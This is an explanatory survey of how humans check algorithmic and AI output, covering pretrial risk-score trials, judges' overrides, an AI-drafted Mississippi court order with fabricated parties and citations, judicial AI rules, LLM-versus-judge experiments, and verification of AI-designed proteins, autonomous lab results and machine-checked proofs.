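*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a trial in Dane County, which it calls the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in criminal justice. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The court received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, judicial officers who handle first hearings, made the decisions, though some papers on the trial call them judges.

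Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, N, would behave if released without bail. Without the printout, commissioners release 560 of those N, so they set unnecessary bail for N − 560. With the printout, they release 580, so they set unnecessary bail for N − 580. The second number is 20 lower whatever N is. The trial can therefore show whether the printout changed the number of unnecessary bail decisions, but not how many there were.

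Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial. The full counts appear in the preprint of that paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024):

| | Commissioner did not see the recommendation | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
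| Released without payment when the program favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set cash bail when the program favoured release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners agreed with the program in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing its advice and in 75.5 per cent when they saw it, a rise of only 5.6 percentage points. A court that knew only the higher figure might conclude that its commissioners relied heavily on the program, when they would have made most of the same decisions anyway.

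Commissioners who saw the recommendation made about as many mistakes as those who did not, counting both unnecessary bail and releases followed by a new crime. Danser and colleagues found no improvement in the final results either. The advice changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45 per cent without payment when they saw the scores and 58 per cent when they did not. But across all scores, 28 per cent of defendants committed a new crime when commissioners had the scores and 27 per cent when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

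Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent some time out of jail. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the scores would look less accurate than they were.

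The other explanation is that bail has little effect. The researchers estimate that the commissioner's choice of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime through bail, although it could still have spared people bail they did not need.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the program had made the decisions alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range. Even so, the program would clearly have set more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. The commissioners' decisions were better than the program's would have been if one case of unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data do not show whose decisions were better. Llama 3, a general-purpose language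 model given the same facts, was also harsher than the commissioners.

Part of this result depends on the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. The program recommended it in about 36 per cent of cases, while commissioners set it in about 25 per cent. A stricter rule will usually impose cash bail on more people who would have complied if released, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. The trial is good evidence against letting the PSA decide under Dane County's rules, but weaker evidence that commissioners are better at judging who is dangerous.

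### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by comparing each judge with the program at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the program but ranks defendants in the same order will do exactly as well as the rule, so any difference in misconduct must come from ranking them differently.

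The researchers still had to estimate how the low-scoring defendants whom judges detained would have behaved. They relied on the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that among low scorers, 14 per cent of those released misbehave under judges who release 90 per cent of the group, and 15 per cent under judges who release 95 per cent. Extending this trend suggests that about 16 per cent would misbehave if a judge released them all. The conclusions depend on this projection, but they were similar when the researchers extended the trend in other ways.

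The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the program at the same release rates, an increase of 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

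The better judges were hard to tell apart from the others. They overrode the program about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They were no more experienced, and their politics and release rates were not much different, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the program lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a new program to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts available to the original program. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so they were probably adding something useful. The other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

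The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and too little to the officer's warnings. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required addiction treatment or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

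Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, which a court would need to do before letting only those judges override the program. Training all judges to look at the more useful facts may be more practical, though the study did not test whether this works.

The city's procedure also gave judges little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. The judge typically asked the defendant no questions, and a prosecutor was almost never present. The study is strong evidence against overrides made this way. A judge who had time to question the defendant might do better, or might just form more misleading impressions.

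These results conflict less with Dane County's than they first appear to. The mid-Atlantic city had tested its program on local defendants, and its scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much more sophisticated model, whereas the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County. The studies also made different comparisons, one between judges and an equally strict program and the other between judges and a program harsher than they were. Neither study can show how judges and algorithms compare in general.

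### When the score stays the same but the advice changes

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changes judges' decisions. Kentucky judges already had the risk levels when the state began recommending release without money bail in 2011, so Albright could separate the two effects.

Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the state made no recommendation, before and after the reform. Decisions without money bail rose by 50 per cent in the cases with a recommendation. Some of this rise may have come from the scores, because the reform also required judges to consider them, which not all judges had done before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, Albright found that the recommendation itself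 increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

A second check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a program that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points. That increase is hard to explain unless the recommendation itself influenced judges, apart from any information it gave them about risk.

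The mid-Atlantic data show a similar pattern. Judges there override more than half of the recommendations to detain, but the recommendation still affects many of their decisions. Their release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

Whoever turns scores into recommendations therefore has much of the control, as does whoever sets the threshold in tuberculosis screening. Kentucky changed thousands of decisions by telling judges what a given level of risk should mean, without making the predictions more accurate.

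### Which judge a defendant gets

Individual judges can respond very differently to the same kind of advice, which Kentucky's average does not show. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where a program recommended release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed this advice less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time.

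When judges departed from the advice, it was often because they gave more weight than the program did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. Judges' ages, previous jobs and districts also helped to predict how often they followed the advice. But half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

Judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did. The reoffending rate was no different between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. This comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, so it doesn't depend on guessing how the detained defendants would have behaved, but it does require the two groups of judges to have had similar caseloads. If they did, the stricter judges were jailing many more people without making the public measurably safer. Racial gaps in detention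 were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). According to the summary in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of AI and judging, judges often departed from the tool's advice, and its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool suggested, while black offenders tended to receive longer sentences.

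Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This result is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score. The legislature may have wanted this trade-off, since the tool was meant to keep low-risk people out of prison.

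### Two readings of frequent overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They report that an earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but rated more than half of them at serious risk of bias. The Dane County trial, which had a much stronger design, found no improvement.

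On one reading, the overrides are somewhat reassuring. Critics had feared that judges would treat a score as a shortcut and stop thinking, but frequent overrides suggest that judges still use their own discretion. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to jail someone, so a person whom the program wrongly rated as dangerous had a real chance of going home. A minority of the judges noticed things that the program had missed.

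But a decision that departs from the recommendation may not be a considered response to it. In Dane County, when the program recommended cash bail, commissioners who saw the recommendation released the defendant without payment in about 48 per cent of cases, compared with about 57 per cent for commissioners who had not seen it. Most of these apparent overrides would therefore have happened without the program.

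Other evidence suggests that overrides reflect inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of minor offences and detaining safer people accused of serious ones.

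A program trained only to imitate those judges did better than they did. It had learned their habits without the case-to-case variation, which must therefore have made their decisions worse on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a program trained to predict misconduct could reduce it by up to 24.7 per cent, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

Both readings are partly right, but the second explains more of the evidence from bail hearings. If judges mostly overrode the program because of relevant facts about defendants, those with similar caseloads should override it at similar rates, and the people they chose to release should turn out to be safer than it predicted. But RAND found large differences between judges, and most of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city made results worse. Judges who never follow good advice blindly can still lose much of its benefit, as did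 the radiologists who gave correct predictions too little weight.

Even so, courts need not forbid overrides, because most pretrial tools are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six of them, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. A score of 0.7 means that if one picks a defendant who later misbehaved and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher risk score 70 per cent of the time. In the other cases it ranks them wrongly or equally, which leaves room for a judge with better information to improve on it. But two judges can override equally often, with one improving the results and the other making them worse, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much good their discretion does.

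### What the measured outcomes leave out

All these comparisons measure decisions by how well they predict misconduct, but judges often have other things to consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A sentence is also meant to punish and deter, so a judge may imprison someone for a serious crime even if that person is unlikely to reoffend. Young people tend to get higher risk scores, but a judge may see a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy. Some of the overrides in Virginia may therefore have been sound decisions about punishment even if they were poor predictions. The longer sentences for black offenders are much harder to defend on that ground.

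The problem is smaller for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately, so the judges were not simply focusing on the most serious risks. If a judge there overrides the score to detain people for other reasons, such as to punish them before trial, the judge is failing at the job the law has set.

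Even the outcomes that researchers do measure are imperfect, because a new arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. Two people who behave the same way can therefore have different records, and a program trained on those records may learn the difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

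Different mistakes also harm different people. D'Amour points out that a lender loses money when it wrongly approves a loan, but the applicant bears most of the harm when it wrongly refuses one. In a bail hearing, a defendant who is wrongly released may injure a member of the public, while one who is detained unnecessarily may lose a job or a home. In the Dane County study, the commissioners clearly outperform the program only if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. A risk score can't settle whether that ratio is right. A county makes a similar judgement, whether or not it states a number, when it decides which scores should lead to a recommendation of cash bail.

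## Judgments drafted with generative AI

A judge who uses a risk score still has to write the reasons for the decision. Generative AI, software that produces text on request, can now write those reasons too. This weakens the duty to give reasons, because courts treat written reasons as evidence that the judge has reasoned. That evidence was always imperfect, but writing an explanation requires a judge to think about the case at least enough to produce it. A judge who signs a generated explanation may not have thought about the case even that much.

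A language model can also write plausible reasons for opposite results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes and asked how five fictional judges from a classic article on legal philosophy would decide it. The model wrote reasons for two of the judges to uphold the conviction and for two others to overturn it, and suggested that the fifth might abstain. Posner and Saran then told the model to decide the case itself, following each of the five philosophies in turn. It upheld the conviction every time, citing the law when asked for a strictly legal approach and citing policy and morality when asked to consider them.

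A persuasive draft is weak evidence that its conclusion is right, because the judge could have asked for the opposite conclusion and received an equally persuasive draft. An appeal court sees only the draft the judge signed.

### What each use leaves to check

Judges can use AI for tasks that affect their reasoning to very different degrees.

| Use | What someone must check | What the check can miss |
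|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | That each case or statute exists and supports the point | A case on the other side that the search did not find |
| Summarising documents | Each fact the decision depends on, against the original | Something important that the summary left out |
| Editing | Whether any change alters the meaning | Little, if the judge compares the two versions |
| Drafting reasons | Every fact, quotation and legal step, and whether these were the judge's reasons | A sound argument that played no part in the decision |
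| Proposing an outcome | The whole case, from the file, preferably before seeing the proposal | The proposal's influence on a judge who saw it first |

Checking that a source exists is much like a confirmatory test in medicine, because whether a legal database contains the case does not depend on what the model wrote.

Summaries are harder to check, because the reader has to notice what is missing. GPT-4o could not process the full trial judgment in the war crimes case, so Posner and Saran gave it a summary. Whether the defendant seemed sympathetic did not affect its decisions. It did affect those of some newer models that read the full documents, and the researchers suspect that the summaries had left out the subtle details that made the difference. Those details were legally irrelevant, but a summary could just as easily leave out a relevant one.

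Only the judge can know whether the reasons in a draft match the real ones. A judge who noted the outcome and the main grounds before anyone requested a draft would have something to compare the draft with.

### The Mississippi order

In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked it. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. The order also attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may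 not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated 20 July. When the state asked it to restore the original to the record, the court refused and called the errors "clerical". In October Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the inaccuracies in a letter to the judge.

In reply, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public documents in the court file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. This early draft had skipped that review, which he blamed on "a lapse in human oversight". From then on, a second clerk would independently review every draft before it reached him, and printed copies of all cited cases would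 be attached to the final draft.

That explains the first order but not the corrected one, which still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Whoever corrected the order seems not to have looked up every case in it, even though the court already knew that the draft contained fabricated material.

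Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In August 2026 the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over, News From The States reported. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

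On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and, in a step it rarely takes, ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. The court criticised "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". It also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so the ruling does not establish that an invented citation alone is enough to overturn a decision. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contains the two orders. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

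The clerk could have caught the errors before the order came out by comparing the draft with the list of parties and the text of the law. Later reviews might have caught them too, but nothing prevented someone from posting a draft that had skipped them. Instead, the other side's lawyers, who knew who was in the case, caught the errors. The judge had removed the original order from public view, and the Fifth Circuit could examine it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, which the court said it was "lucky" to have.

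The new procedure in Wingate's chambers should catch invented cases, because every cited case must be printed. It would catch invented witnesses only if the second clerk also compares the draft with the record. The procedure adds a second clerk's review but does not require the judge to do anything new.

These errors were also easy to find. If the draft had used real parties and real cases to argue for a conclusion the judge had never worked through, the state's lawyers might have disagreed with it, but they could not have told that the reasoning wasn't the judge's own.

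### Rules for judges who use AI

Besides the Mississippi case, there was one in New Jersey, where a federal judge blamed fabricated case law on a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). In a Northwestern University survey released in March 2026, more than 60 per cent of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22 per cent used one weekly or daily.

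The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. It warns judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify anything AI produces. It only suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual courts can set their own policies. New York's state courts require employees to complete a training course before using AI and limit them to approved tools.

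The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has gone further. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to the summary in *England*, from Scottish Legal News, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, which would rule out using a public search tool as the Mississippi clerk did. The judiciary has begun with lower-risk tasks, such as transcribing, redacting documents and building chronologies.

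The ban on letting AI displace the judge's reasoning is the most important of these rules and the hardest to enforce. A judge who thinks through a case and then approves a generated draft produces the same document as one who approves it after a quick read. The parties may not learn that AI was involved, because the English judiciary's separate AI guidance says judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

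It would make sense to require judges to disclose when AI drafts reasons or proposes an outcome, but not when it corrects spelling. A party who knows that AI drafted the reasons has cause to look up every citation. The case for not disclosing AI use is that judges have long used their clerks' drafts without saying so, and that readers would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every judgment. Courts could also keep the generated drafts, so that an appeal court with serious doubts would not depend on luck to see them. Judges would probably object that this exposes their private deliberations, so access would have to be exceptional.

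A bill introduced in New York's Senate in November 2026 relies on discipline instead. Under the bill, a judge would commit misconduct by issuing an order that contains "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or case law that do not exist. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. The sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, plans to push for the bill in 2027.

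The bill would give judges a personal reason to check their citations. But as the Queens Daily Eagle describes it, it might not cover invented parties or witnesses, which accounted for much of the Mississippi order. It also would not apply to a judge who signs AI-generated reasons without thinking about them, as long as every case they cite is real.

### When models follow the law more closely than judges

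The rules all assume that the judge's own reasoning is worth protecting. The best evidence against that assumption comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeats an earlier experiment on 61 US federal judges with OpenAI's GPT-5 in their place. In the experiment, a woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law, as presented in the experiment, would cap such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

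The researchers varied three things to produce eight versions of the case. They changed which of the two states the accident happened in, with both people living in the other, and whether the woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character. They also changed whether the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers treated the state where both people lived as the one with that relationship.

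GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Sympathy for one side made no significant difference to the choices of GPT-5 or the judges.

The gap is largest where the correct answer is most open to dispute. In the study, 10 of 13 judges followed Wyoming's clear rule, compared with 22 of 48 who gave the expected answer under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. Some judges may have weighed them differently.

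But discretion does not excuse all of the 26 unexpected answers from South Dakota. In 14 of them, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states, because one had moved after the accident. The test depends on where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-5 did not make this mistake, which is an injustice to a plaintiff who loses $500,000 because of it.

Other judges may have departed from the law on purpose. They applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law required it in 46 per cent, perhaps because they thought it unfair to leave a badly injured woman without full compensation. The sample is too small to be sure. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, might count this in the judges' favour. Kansas's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment.

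The results of the war crimes experiment are harder to defend on those grounds. The judges had to decide whether a conviction required proof that the defendant had specifically directed his help towards the crime. When precedent supported the conviction, they upheld it every time for a defendant who mocked the tribunal, but only 40 per cent of the time for one who regretted the violence. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 24 of 25 runs for the first defendant and all 25 for the second. Only 31 judges took part, across four versions of the case.

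### Why consistency does not settle who may judge

In these experiments, the better models treated like cases alike. This is an advantage for a defendant whose sentence might otherwise depend on which judge hears the case. But running GPT-5 200 times is more like asking one judge the same question 200 times than asking 200 judges, and a model can be consistently wrong. In every run, an older model, GPT-4.1, chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming.

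The experiments also left out much of what judges do. The facts of the accident case were already decided, and both cases included arguments from each side. Nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying or notice that a lawyer had missed the main point. An AI that applies the law perfectly to a prepared file could still be bad at working out disputed facts, such as who was driving the car.

Posner and Saran themselves reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. Its decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and the researchers think few people would prefer students to professional judges. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students' lack of experience with witnesses and difficult lawyers does not make them wrong to apply a precedent that an experienced judge ignores. The researchers' stronger argument is that there is no agreed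 standard for when a judge should depart from the formal law, so counting departures cannot show who judged better.

A higher score also could not give a model the authority to judge. People accept rulings they dislike partly because elections and appointments give them some say in who the judges are. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept judgments from a machine they could not influence in this way. Posner and Saran would let AI decide some low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges.

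For now, courts could use a model's strength without letting it decide cases. A judge could write the reasons first and then ask a model to look for mistakes, such as using the parties' addresses on the wrong date. The judge would still have to check each objection, but the reasoning would begin with the judge. If a model wrote the decisions, its errors could be harder to correct than a judge's. The Fifth Circuit could send the Mississippi case to a different judge, but if every court used a model that misunderstood Wyoming law as GPT-4.1 did, a new judge who relied on it would repeat the mistake.

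## How science checks what AI proposes

Experiments can often show whether a scientific claim is true, but not whether a judge chose the right sentence. In science, an algorithm usually proposes a candidate, such as a molecule that might block a disease, or a claim, such as a new theorem. Scientists normally rely on the proposal only after somebody has tested the candidate in a laboratory, checked the proof or read the work critically.

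An experiment or a computer-checked proof can settle a question that an expert would otherwise have to answer by judgement. The expert still has to ask the right question and check that the result answers it.

### Measuring which proteins work

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so an early test of a newly designed protein is whether it binds to its target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, that its general-purpose models could design such proteins using reasoning and code.

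凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a laboratory test of proteins designed by GPT-6.2. The model received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to fit them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory and found that 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

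About nine in ten designs failed, but the procedure still worked because researchers could measure which ones succeeded instead of having to guess. A chemist asked to approve or reject each design on a screen would have had little evidence to judge by.

The measurement can also be wrong. If it showed binding for 1 per cent of the roughly 290 proteins that don't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false. According to a Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), one target accounted for 18 of the successes and another, TrkA, for only one. That single success could easily be such an error, so it would be the first to measure again by another method.

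Nobody tested the designs that the specialised models had filtered out, so the laboratory cannot say how many good ones it lost. Tuberculosis screening has the same problem, but missing a sick person is more serious than missing a good design, which may matter little to a laboratory with 35 successes.

OpenAI also redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and a far higher share of these designs bound their targets. Of 182 new designs for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of antibodies already used as treatments. These rates are probably higher because the starting proteins were already known to bind, which made the task easier. For small proteins designed from scratch, the 10.9 per cent success rate is below the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Those two rates are only loosely comparable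 unless both laboratories used the same targets and the same standard for binding.

The order was reversed on one computer benchmark, where 43.7 per cent of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. But this kind of score is a prediction of how a protein will behave, so it can't replace the laboratory test.

Binding is also only one step towards a medicine. According to oaoage, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. People choose those tests and decide what counts as passing. They also decide whether the target is worth blocking, which a binding measurement cannot show.

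### When software also reads the measurement

Some measurements need much more interpretation, and software can now do that too. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that all 58 would be stable or nearly so.

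The A-Lab's software proposed ingredients and temperatures, drawing on recipes in the scientific literature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Other software interpreted the measurements and estimated how much of each product was the intended compound. If the intended compound made up less than half of the product, the system could change the recipe and try again.

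X-ray diffraction produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. To identify the crystal, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would produce and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement. Different structures can produce very similar patterns, so a good fit does not prove that the structure is right.

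Suppose the computer predicts a new compound in which two metals occupy alternating positions. The furnace instead produces a material chemists have known for decades, in which the same metals are mixed at random over those positions. The two materials' diffraction patterns share their strongest peaks, but the ordered compound should also produce a few weak ones. A chemist would look for these weak peaks before announcing a discovery. Software that starts from the predicted structure may accept the fit even if they are missing.

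In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined each of the A-Lab's products. They found four recurring errors in the analysis and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They blamed two general weaknesses. Automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable, and the predictions often ignored the possibility that elements share crystal positions at random.

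Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a human could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which ran experiments for 17 days and changed recipes that failed. It does less to justify the word "novel" in the paper's title, because establishing that a material is new requires the analysis that Ceder conceded a human could do better.

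The A-Lab took real measurements, but its check was not independent of its prediction. The prediction left out disorder, and the software then looked for the predicted structure, so the same error could affect both steps, just as one scar can mislead two medical tests. It would not have taken much work for an experienced chemist to examine 41 diffraction patterns before publication. A laboratory that made thousands of compounds might not be able to do this for every one, but it could still check those it meant to announce as discoveries.

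### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematical proofs can be checked without laboratory experiments. A proof assistant, such as the widely used program Lean, checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

Machines can check far more than people could. According to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and a machine checked about 17 million lines of proof code. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read them all.

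Unlike a judge's reasons, a proof does not have to describe how its author reached the conclusion, so it doesn't matter whether the author chose the answer before composing the argument. If every step is valid, a proof that a model found by trial and error is as good as one that took a mathematician ten years.

A proof checker like Lean cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's main library of mathematics, for example, defines division by zero to give zero. The statement "there is a number x for which 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a very short proof that takes x to be zero. Every step of the proof is valid, but whoever translated the statement into Lean forgot to exclude zero.

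A person who wants to rely on a machine-checked proof therefore has a short list of things to read:

- **The definitions.** A familiar word may have an unfamiliar meaning in the code, as "divide" does here.
- **The assumptions.** If nothing can satisfy them, the theorem is true but empty. One can prove anything at all about even prime numbers greater than 2, because there are none.
- **The axioms.** A proof may depend on an extra unproved assumption, and Lean can list every one that it uses.
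- **The conclusion.** It may be weaker than the announcement.

This is far less to read than 17 million lines, but it requires more expertise than one might expect from the length, because the reader has to know what theorem was intended.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Five physicists and mathematicians had to check OpenAI's October 2026 proof on one of the hardest problems in physics. The proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had shown that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof did, solving half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open.

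OpenAI gave the result to a team of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their duties as understanding the proof, verifying it, writing a readable explanation, checking which earlier work it used and deciding how to release it. The physicist David Gross chairs the team, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem, so the team was well placed to judge what a solution must contain.

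The written proof runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The committee began with the Lean version. Its report of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question for people was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

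The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. When a proof shows that something with certain properties exists, a different theory might also satisfy the list of properties if the list is too short. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem because its proof was valid. Someone had to know the physics well enough to see that a property was missing. This is a very clear case of useful human review, but the conditions were unusually good. The reviewers were leading experts in the subject and had weeks to work. They could demand more than the company had offered and withhold the material until they were satisfied.

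The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Proof assistants do not check for this, because a formal proof has to contain or import every result it uses but does not have to name who first thought of the method.

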